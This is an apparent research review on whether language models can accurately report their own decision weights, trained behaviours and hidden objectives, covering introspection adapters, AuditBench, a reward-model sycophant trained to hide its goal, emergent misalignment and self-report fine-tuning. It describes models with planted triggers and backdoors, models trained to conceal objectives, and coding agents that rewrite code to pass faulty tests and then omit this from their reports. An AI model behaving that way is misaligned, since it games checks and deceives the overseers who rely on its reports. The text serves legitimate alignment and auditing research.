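A model can report a random weight accurately even if the report doesn't depend on the weight. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could separately teach the model to choose high ceilings for him and to describe him as someone who likes high ceilings. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term *causal bypassing* for cases where training produces a true report that isn't caused by the state it describes. They argue that the difference matters for safety because a model's stored facts about itself can't cover every new situation, while a report that depends on the state itself might stay accurate when the situation changes. Plunkett and colleagues left open whether the reports they found depended on the weights or bypassed them.

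Other researchers disagree about how to interpret the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the study controls well for guessing from the input, but hold that introspection in a strict sense also requires a model to represent its own states as states. Lindsey is more favourable, and infers that models know about tendencies acquired through fine-tuning at least partly through an introspective mechanism, because they can still report a tendency when training installs it only by adding a single pattern to the network's activity. But that pattern could also change the behaviour and the model's description of it separately.

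Causal bypassing happens in practice. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal quantities, such as how active a neuron was at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had evidently been working out the value from other information that normally goes with it. Training on overwritten values largely fixed this and made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The fix didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

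A decision weight is much harder to overwrite than a neuron, because nobody knows exactly where it is. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) is the closest attempt. It repeated the first experiment on open models with 100 characters and no report training. Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose correctly, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately as training went on. In a longer study of that model, an early version's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By a later version, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can act on a set of weights for a long time before it can report them. With Gemma 4, too, only the larger model reported well, although its reports didn't show the same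 delay.

The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the reverse of the truth. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. Untrained models above the smallest size did better than chance, which the researchers attribute to common sense guiding both the choices and the reports.

They then looked inside the network for the difference by comparing 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new character, but only one reported accurately. In the accurate reporters, the layers most important for choosing and for reporting were both centred on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting was still centred on layer 38, but choosing was centred on layer 49. Information that first appears at layer 49 would come too late for a reporting process at layer 38. In a smaller Qwen model that couldn't otherwise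 report accurately, training only roughly the first quarter to half of the layers made its reports much better.

To test the overlap directly, the researchers switched on only the trained components that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share. This is good evidence that choosing and reporting can use the same stored information, so complete bypassing is less likely in these models.

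However, the accurate reporters were all built on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the two groups also differed in how much training they had received. Within the earlier version alone, the overlap between choosing and reporting was only slightly greater for characters whose weights it reported better ($r = 0.197$, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375). The two groups' overlap scores also covered some of the same range, so a developer can't yet use the method to decide whether to trust a particular report.

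### Reporting which part of a prompt mattered

Two other groups instead trained models to explain which part of the prompt made the difference in their decisions. Researchers can check these explanations by changing that part and running the model again.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, were removed. The training labels recorded how the model behaved before training. A second training objective kept the model's behaviour close to the original. With this objective, when the new behaviour disagreed with the old label, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without it, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The match with the new behaviour partly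 addresses the problem that training changes the behaviour being reported, and memorised labels alone would not easily explain it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short function did in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`. The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models' predictions also improved on prompts from another source and on planted hints, which were absent from the training. Before training, for example, Qwen3-8B always said that its judgement of a moral dilemma would change if the user's opinion were removed. After training, it said this in 82% of the cases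 where the opinion had swayed it and 9% of those where it hadn't.

The study also tested whether a second model could learn to predict the first one's behaviour, a comparison that is missing for decision weights. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model, was about as accurate on new cases as the trained Qwen models just from reading the transcripts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found that the same two models had an advantage in explaining themselves on a narrower task with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the behaviour is more varied.

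Open questions were harder for the models than yes-or-no ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain in their own words why they had done something. The larger model got better at naming a planted hint as the cause (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one didn't improve. To test explanations of other behaviour, they gave them to another model that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A developer asking about a model's motives would be asking this kind of open question.

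### Whether a decision weight is a motive

The experiments score only the reported weight, which doesn't explain why an attribute counts. In the example, Macbeth's weight of 90 for ceiling height came from a random number generator, so there is no reason for it that he could discover. If the model added that he likes high ceilings because they remind him of his castle, the weight would still be right, but the explanation would be invented.

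The coding agent's report would have the same gap. Even if it accurately reported giving great weight to passing the tests, we still wouldn't know whether it misread the task, wanted the reward or meant harm. The regression also measures only the attributes that researchers include. If the agent cared most about something they left out, its report could be accurate for every included attribute and still omit that one.

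A weight also doesn't show that the model is pursuing an outcome. Macbeth makes a single hypothetical choice between two condos, and the task ends there. If someone else bought condo B and he then looked for another way to get high ceilings, that persistence would suggest a goal.

Measuring weights under different conditions could still help to test a claim about motives. For example, researchers could estimate the weight an agent puts on passing tests when it believes its work will be scored and when it believes it won't. If the weight nearly disappeared when the agent expected no scoring, reward-seeking would become a more likely explanation and a misread task a less likely one. A model that could predict this change in its own weights would be reporting something closer to a motive than any model in these experiments has reported.

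## Describing behaviour learned in training, and the goal behind it

Researchers have to list the attributes before they can ask a model for its decision weights. A developer who suspects a coding agent has picked up a bad habit may not know which attributes to list. An open description, such as "I change failing tests so that they pass", would be more useful, ideally along with the goal behind the habit. Several groups have tried to get such descriptions from fine-tuned models, at first simply by asking.

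### Naming a behaviour without practice

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One model learned to make risky choices. Lindsey recounts that when the researchers asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Another learned to write code with security flaws and could then say "The code I write is insecure", an example that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also cites. Nobody had trained these models to report anything about themselves, and the conversations contained no examples of their behaviour to infer it from.

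"Risk-seeking" describes a disposition but doesn't specify how often the model takes risks. One explanation is that the training examples strengthen something like the concept of risk-taking inside the network, which then affects both the model's choices and its self-description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a tiny change can produce the effect. The simplest kind of adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the model's own weights stay fixed, was enough. Adding a single pattern to the network's activity also worked. The patterns were specific to each kind of behaviour, which counts against a single general mechanism for self-description.

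The most goal-like task in Betley and colleagues' study was a dialogue game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a conversation over many turns to get another player to say a secret word without realising what the model is doing. The fine-tuned models showed some awareness of this behaviour too. A model that reports what it is doing in this game names an outcome, not just a tendency such as being risk-seeking. But the report would be just as accurate if the model had only learned a style of conversation that usually leads to the word. Researchers could test for a goal by blocking the model's usual ways of steering and seeing whether it finds others.

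### One adapter for many models

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly trained models to report what they had learned. They made 4,760 altered copies of a model, each trained to bring up a different topic only after a secret trigger. One copy brought up the NBA, the American basketball league, if a message began "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies without showing them the trigger.

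In another experiment, each copy had learned to write news stories about one event, and a separate adapter had to report the headline that the copy's stories shared. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 for a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

| | Reporting a hidden topic | Reporting a headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
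| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on new examples of its own task and was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter also worked when the behaviour depended on an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible character in the message (4.66). But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it failed all 100 test cases in each of five models. They suggest that a network can recognise a code without being able to produce it, much as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form. If so, models may be much worse at reporting *when* they do something than *what* they do.

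In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviour. They fine-tuned 682 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, covering eight categories of behaviour. Some copies had harmless quirks, such as bringing tidal pools into any conversation, and some followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Others played harmful characters or misbehaved only after a trigger. The researchers trained the main adapter on six of the categories and held some copies back for testing.

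If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour and $A$ is the adapter, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a general question about the model's behaviour and $y$ is a correct description of it. The loss is high when the copy with the adapter attached gives a low probability to the correct description. Training changes only $A$, to reduce the average loss over all the copies. Because every copy shares the same adapter, memorising one copy's behaviour doesn't help with the next. The adapter has to make the answer depend on $\Delta_i$, which is the only thing that differs between them.

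Shenoy and colleagues then added a stage to reduce false reports. They collected the adapter's answers about copies it had not trained on, had another model score them for accuracy from 1 to 10, and trained the adapter to prefer the accurate answers to the inaccurate ones.

Unlike self-prediction training, this method needn't change how the model behaves in use, because developers can attach the adapter to ask questions and then remove it. However, the labels describe what the researchers meant to teach each copy, not what it was measured doing. Some copies in one category never showed the intended behaviour in testing, but the researchers kept them in the training data, so the reports labelled correct for those copies described their behaviour falsely. In a test on a smaller model, leaving those copies out made no significant difference.

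### How well the reports find hidden behaviour

The main test was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a known behaviour or goal in order to test detection methods. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that works only on the test cases and presents it as a full solution. They made four models with each behaviour, 56 in all. They then collected conversations in which a model had admitted its behaviour, rewrote the answers to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions so that they would not confess.

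An investigator, itself a language model, chats with each model and can use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. Shenoy and colleagues report that it succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity.

The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues, in their own account of the benchmark, report a 58% success rate with the best tool, which has another model write many text openings for the target to continue. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The adapter therefore helps considerably, but an outsider with many good prompts does almost as well without any self-report.

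The 59% also doesn't measure how accurate the models' reports are, because the investigator can ask many questions, follow up and guess ten times. By a more direct measure, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. That is impressive for models trained not to disclose their behaviour, but a developer still wouldn't know which of a model's many answers to believe.

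Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found the document-trained models easier to investigate and more likely to confess. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, so its report is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a report from a model trained only on examples.

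The grading also gives credit to reports that leave out the reason for a behaviour. One model with a planted behaviour "cares strongly about animal welfare" and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Shenoy and colleagues instruct the grader to count the report "I will consistently reference animal welfare" as a match, because it identifies the same concern. This is sensible if the aim is to give an investigator a lead. But mentioning animals often is a different behaviour from withholding information to protect them, and only the second suggests a goal. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify the subject of its behaviour, but not that it knows what the behaviour is for.

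### More models, more variety, and false reports

The adapters worked better on larger models. In Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports about unseen behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so the rise can't be explained just by larger models being more willing to talk about themselves.

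Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but mostly with behaviours like those in the training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model on between one and seven categories. The share of correct reports about unseen behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. This makes it doubtful that adding more categories alone would get models to report their goals, at least at this size.

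Even the simplest kind of adapter, applied to one layer, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. For a quirk that made the model add warnings about protective gear, Shenoy and colleagues found related words in the model's middle layers even with no adapter attached, although the words faded before the final layers. They conclude that the adapter draws out information the model already has, much like the information about answer length that Dong and colleagues found with probes but models couldn't report.

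But the adapters also learned which kinds of answer were common in training. When the researchers added 100 copies that played harmless, helpful characters to the training data, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that these examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. The reports therefore depended partly on the adapter's training data, and not only on the behaviour of the model being described.

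The same expectations produce false reports. The adapter tends to describe one of the behaviours from training even when it is attached to a model that has none of them, and Shenoy and colleagues found this especially pronounced with the original Llama. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to question a model straight from its main training, with no planted behaviour. In another test, the researchers gave a model a hidden behaviour first, then trained an adapter on altered copies of that model without ever mentioning the original behaviour. The adapter reported the behaviour in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers planted it after training the adapter. The rate without an adapter was zero, so the adapter could sometimes report a behaviour the model had before the adapter was trained.

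### A separate adapter for each model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The adapter always detected a model that inserted French phrases into English replies after a trigger, but never one that switched entirely to French after a trigger. When they trained the phrase-inserting behaviour with different settings, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. When it failed, it usually described a behaviour the model didn't have.

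Their alternative is to train a new adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They run the model on prompts $P_i$ from this data and on ordinary prompts $N_i$, record its internal activity $h$ just before it answers, and take the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(P_i) - h(N_i)\right].$$

The pattern $v$ should represent what the model learned to do on the special prompts. The researchers then train the adapter to make this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. With this training alone, a model that had learned to reply in French might answer these questions in French instead of saying that it replies in French. An extra term in the loss prevents this by keeping the model's activity close to what is typical when it describes something in plain English.

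For each of 100 questions, the researchers sampled five answers and counted a success if any answer described the behaviour. The new adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and detected something in all seven models with a hidden behaviour. False descriptions of behaviour fell from 59% of all answers to 29%. But like Goel and colleagues' adapters, the new ones did not reliably identify when the behaviour occurs, and often gave a made-up trigger.

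Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether the adapter only summarises the fine-tuning data by training adapters for five stages of the same French-switching model. At the two earliest stages, before the model had properly learned to switch, the adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once it had learned, they succeeded on more than half. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the reports must depend on what the model had learned from it.

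They also checked whether models reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training on something narrow makes a model misbehave much more broadly. One model had learned only to give false answers to trivia questions, but under certain instructions it also made false statements about other things. With the introspection adapter, the model never reported this. With the new adapter, it gave reports such as "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true", and an automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 answers as correct descriptions of the broad behaviour. However, independent raters checked a sample of reports from the three models with emergent misalignment and accepted only about 30% of those the judge had classed as broad.

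Anyone who read a training set full of false answers might also guess that the model would lie elsewhere. A harder case is the model that learned to respond to numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig. Its training data contained no nationalist text, yet it began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era. For this model, the per-model adapter gave only 13 broad descriptions in 500 answers, and the introspection adapter gave 37. The method therefore did worst where the data offered the fewest clues. However, the researchers attribute this to a technical problem, which is that the model's activity already had something German about it on ordinary prompts.

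Even the broad reports describe only dispositions. "I tend to say things that are not true" covers more situations than "I say the capital of Latvia is Paris", but it leaves out the purpose of the lies.

### Sixteen habits and no objective

The best test so far of whether an adapter can report a goal uses a model organism whose many odd habits all serve one objective. To train chatbots, developers often use a *reward model*, a separate program that imitates human raters by scoring the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot might learn to exploit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built what they call a reward-model sycophant, a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users wouldn't want it.

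They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes. To check whether it had learned more than 47 separate habits, they tested it on the five mistakes left out of this later training and found that it had begun to exploit those as well.

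The model also exploited mistakes it had only just read about. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code. Asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. A fixed set of habits would not explain this. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from training. That is close to the definition of a goal used here, and this model meets it about as well as any model organism has.

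Shenoy and colleagues used a later copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. They attached the introspection adapter, asked 100 general questions, and counted how many of the 52 habits the model reported. It reported 16, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a habit the model had picked up by generalising, without being directly trained on it. But the model never reported trying to get high scores from reward models.

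Suppose the adapter had worked perfectly and the model had named all 52 habits. A developer could then train the model to stop putting chocolate in recipes and to recommend doctors again. But if the model later read that reward models like limericks, it would start writing limericks, and the developer could not have predicted this from the list. If the model had instead reported "I do whatever I think reward models rate highly", the developer could have predicted the limericks as well as everything on the list, and would know that removing the habits one by one leaves their cause in place.

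A list of habits is still useful evidence, because a person who sees chocolate, code blocks and missing medical advice together might work out what connects them. In Marks and colleagues' original experiment, three of four teams of human investigators identified the objective. They inferred it from evidence that included the training data, where all three found the documents about reward models. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. If developers had to ask a model for its habits and then infer the goal themselves, the model would not be reporting its goal.

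### Whether the adapter had a fair chance

Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on models with one behaviour each, and they suggest that it may not identify the root cause when a model has many. One could argue that this is because its training included no examples of a single objective behind dozens of habits.

The number of behaviours can't be the whole explanation, because the model named 16 different habits across 100 questions, and any of those answers could have named the objective instead in a sentence of the usual length. The kind of description used in training matters more. Nearly all the labels described concrete behaviour, such as adding spelling mistakes, so the adapter had little training in identifying what several behaviours have in common.

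A few labels did mention a purpose. For example, the label for a model playing a harmful character could be "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". But "to cause harm" came from the written description of the character, and every model in that category was harmful, so an adapter could learn to add the phrase to its description of any dangerous-sounding behaviour. To learn to detect a purpose, it would need pairs of models that do the same thing for different reasons, and the training included none.

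A bigger complication is that the copy of the sycophant was trained to conceal its objective. In the last stage of training, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who describe the copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used questions designed to draw out the objective and taught the model to prefer answers that kept it hidden. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective. The adapter may therefore have failed because the model had learned not to mention reward models, rather than because the model lacked the information. The adapter did overcome similar training in most of the AuditBench models, but here the training targeted the objective itself, which could explain why the model reported its habits but not its objective.

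Before that last stage, the model could talk about reward models. In one conversation, a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. It replied that the habit came from a bias in the reward models used to train it. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model knew its objective.

The full answer is less clear. The model cited a fictional Oxford study from December 2024 that appeared in its training documents, so it was at least partly repeating what it had read. It also described the habit as a by-product of its training, and answered no when the user asked whether it had an internal rule behind the habit. The claim that flawed training caused the habit is about the past, and it would be equally true of a model that had learned 47 fixed habits and pursued no goal. Only the sycophant could truthfully say "I am trying to please reward models",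 which is a claim about what it will do next.

That contrast suggests a better experiment. Researchers could build many pairs of models with the same habits, where the habits serve an objective in only one model of each pair. They would check the difference by giving both models new ways to pursue the objective, as Marks and colleagues did. Then they would train an adapter to report the objective where there is one. They would test it on pairs with objectives it had never seen, both before and after training the models to conceal them. An adapter that could only list habits would give the same answer for both models in a pair. The results from the sycophant show that an adapter can report many behaviours without reporting the goal that connects them, but they don't show that the goal is impossible to report.

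### Models that call themselves harmful

The self-descriptions of emergently misaligned models sound more like motives. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both datasets made the models harmful in other ways, such as in their advice and their remarks about social groups. The researchers then "realigned" the same models by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage.

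At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmfulness, they scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts. For stated intentions, the model chose between options in hypothetical situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it "if it serves your goals". For self-assessment, the model reported in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful, one of which was to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. None of the prompts showed the model examples of its own behaviour. The figures are averages over the three model sizes.

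| | Wrong trivia answers | After realignment | Insecure code | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessed harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on all three measures. Across 15 models, self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it. This seems right if the answers are used as a rough warning, since the misaligned models reported that something was wrong without having been trained to do so.

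But after realignment on correct trivia answers, the models' stated harmful intentions fell almost to zero while their average harmfulness was still 0.43. The two smaller models accounted for most of this, as the largest fell to 0.18. A developer who relied on the models' own statements would have concluded that realignment had worked on all three. The high correlation mostly reflects the large differences between original, misaligned and realigned models, and stated intentions can track those differences while missing the harmfulness that remains after realignment.

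This result also isn't clear evidence that the models know their motives. The misaligned models may have taken on a *persona*, a character that a model plays consistently, in this case something like a villain. A villain in a story gives bad advice and, if asked, says he would accept harm to get what he wants. The model can do both by staying in character, without examining why it gave any particular piece of advice. Vaugrante and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, that training on misaligned data also teaches a model to describe itself as misaligned.

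If the persona produces the harmful answers, then "I am harmful" is a true report of a broad disposition and useful to a developer. It reports a motive only if the model's stated aims explain its behaviour, since "I am harmful" would be equally true of a model that had only learned to give wrong answers of every kind. There is some reason to doubt that the stated aims explain the behaviour, because in the realigned models they nearly vanished while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

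One could test the persona explanation by telling an ordinary model to play a villain and asking it the same questions. If its self-description matched the misaligned model's, the misaligned model's answers would contain little about that model in particular. A more demanding test would ask each misaligned model about details a generic villain wouldn't know, such as which kinds of harm it causes most often and which it avoids. The models trained on trivia and on code differed in how harmful they were and in the intentions they stated, so each may well have distinct traits to report.

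## Admitting a goal the model has been given

The reward-model sycophant may have left out its objective because it couldn't identify the objective, which would be a failure of *self-knowledge*, or because its training had taught it not to mention it, which would be a failure of *candour*. The experiments so far have mostly concerned self-knowledge. Other researchers have trained models for candour, and some found that training a model to admit small factual errors also led it to admit a secret objective.

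### Not knowing and not saying

Suppose the coding agent edits the test file and reports only that all tests pass. The developer can't tell from this report why the agent didn't state its goal. The agent may have had no usable information about what it was aiming at, or it may have worked out that honest repairs would fail, edited the file for that reason and left this out.

The agent's written reasoning can sometimes show which it was. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts. Two Claude models never cheated and almost always reported the faulty test. The other five cheated in 467 of 600 attempts, mostly by rewriting the program to satisfy the faulty test. Two judge models compared each cheating agent's reasoning with its report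 to the user.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Recognised it but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

In many of the remaining reports, the agents mentioned the special case but didn't admit that it broke the specification. For example, one test required a wrong temperature, which GPT-5.6 Sol called a "calibration expectation". These agents mostly knew what they had done, so the omissions in their reports showed a lack of candour.

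GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have lacked self-knowledge. It never chose the shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas about work, but it cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. It had nothing to conceal when it answered the dilemmas. However, the comparison is loose because the dilemmas differed from the tasks.

Researchers can also test a model's candour by asking it to be honest. Rocchia (2026) reports in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* that Huang and colleagues found that adding "Be honest in your response" made agents disclose flaws in their work much more often in most of eight scenarios. The added sentence contains no information about the flaws. It may have made some agents check their work more carefully, but they already had access to the information they needed.

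Rewarding honest answers could get the coding agent to report why it edited the tests if it can already identify the reason. Otherwise, the same training can at best teach it to answer "I don't know". To report the reason, it would need training that connects its reports to facts it can't yet report. Self-prediction training attempts this for simpler facts.

### Learning to admit a wrong answer

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to give some wrong answers and then admit them. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, to make 770 short conversations. In one pair, the user asks for the term for the death of cells due to injury or disease. The model answers "necrosis", which is right, in one conversation and "apoptosis", which is wrong, in the other. The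 user then asks whether it was telling the truth, and the model says yes after the right answer and no after the wrong one.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both parts of the conversation, so it learned to make the mistakes and to admit them. On new questions, it gave wrong answers 39% of the time, and 96% of the time it correctly said whether its answer was true.

The method depends on teaching the model to give wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, the model became much worse at admitting a hidden objective on two of the four test tasks and revealed no details on any of them. GPT-4.1 could already say whether an answer was true with 99% accuracy, so it had little to learn from the admissions alone. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that accuracy to 72% (guessing would score 50%). Li and colleagues suggest that the admissions have more effect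 when they correct dishonesty that the rest of the training encourages.

Another experiment separated honesty from accuracy. The researchers chose difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 was always wrong and usually gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. In one set of training data, the model called its own answer false and the correct answer true. In the other, it gave the opposite verdicts, which matched its apparent belief but were all mistaken. Training on the correct verdicts did little to make the model admit hidden objectives, while training on the mistaken ones restored much of that effect. The model had evidently learned a general habit of reporting what it believed, whether or not the belief was true.

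Training on wrong answers can make a model less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right. The untrained model got 9% of them wrong, the model trained with the original recipe got 43% wrong, and a new version, trained on wrong answers that the model would never have chosen, got 48% wrong. Training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes by itself raised the error rate to only 11%, but this training transferred far less well to hidden objectives.

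Training on mistakes the model strongly believed gave nearly the same results as training on mistakes it made only occasionally. This counts against the explanation that admitting mistakes taught the model nothing about candour because it believed them. Chaurasia and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference.

### Questioning a model about a secret objective

Li and colleagues tested the trained model on four tasks, each with a secret objective. In one, it arranged travel while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it arranged travel while sharing the user's location with an outside address. In the other two, it tutored a user while trying to obtain the user's email address or to get a suspicious link to the user. The conversations ran for 20 to 150 turns.

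In the hidden condition, the system prompt (instructions that the user doesn't see) contained the secret objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In the control condition, the system prompt contained only the ordinary task. The researchers collected 20 conversations per task in each condition and asked the model each question ten times per conversation. For the most direct question, the model had to choose between answering that it had a secret objective and answering that it didn't.

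They scored the answers with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$, the share of admissions that were true, with recall $R$, the share of secret objectives that the model admitted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Untrained GPT-4.1 never admitted its objective and scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98, with a false-alarm rate of 0–1% in the control condition, so it admitted its objective in roughly 96% or 97% of the trials where it had a secret one. Questions about harm worked less well, partly because an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that models have learned to avoid calling themselves harmful, which would fit their bias toward flattering themselves in other first-person answers.

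Describing the objective was harder for the model than admitting that it existed. The researchers divided each objective into three details, such as the preference for one airline, the airline's name and its higher prices. They counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the ten repetitions. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. The questioning began with the multiple-choice question and gradually became more open. Starting with an open question led to more denials and refusals.

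In a harder test, the prompt also gave the model an innocent objective to mention if it accidentally revealed that it had a second objective. The trained model still revealed this on three of the four tasks, and it mentioned the innocent objective in 10–32% of trials.

The training and test questions differ in several ways:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model admits | A wrong answer to a factual question | A secret objective |
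| Length of the conversation | Two exchanges | 20 to 150 turns |
| Instructions to conceal | None | Explicit |
| Form of the admission | Yes or no | Multiple choice, then a description |
| Source of the information | The earlier answer and general knowledge | The system prompt |

No training example mentions an objective, so this is transfer in the sense used here, and it is broader than any transfer from predicting second characters. But the model could already identify "apoptosis" as wrong, and its secret objective was in the prompt. In both cases, the training changed what the model would say without requiring it to learn anything about itself.

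### An instruction is not yet a goal

Li and colleagues counted an admission as true if they had put a secret objective in the model's prompt, whether or not the model carried it out. The model did so in 45% to 100% of conversations. Every label would therefore stay the same if the question were "Does your prompt contain a secret objective?" Models don't pursue every instruction they receive, so answering that question correctly isn't the same as reporting a goal.

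The researchers also had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then questioned the trained version about the records. The trained version was only slightly worse at detecting the secret objective than when it had done the tasks itself, but it described the objective less fully and was more easily misled by the innocent alternative. With this setup, developers could leave the working model unchanged, so users would never see the extra factual errors. The result also shows that a model can find most of the answer by reading the conversation.

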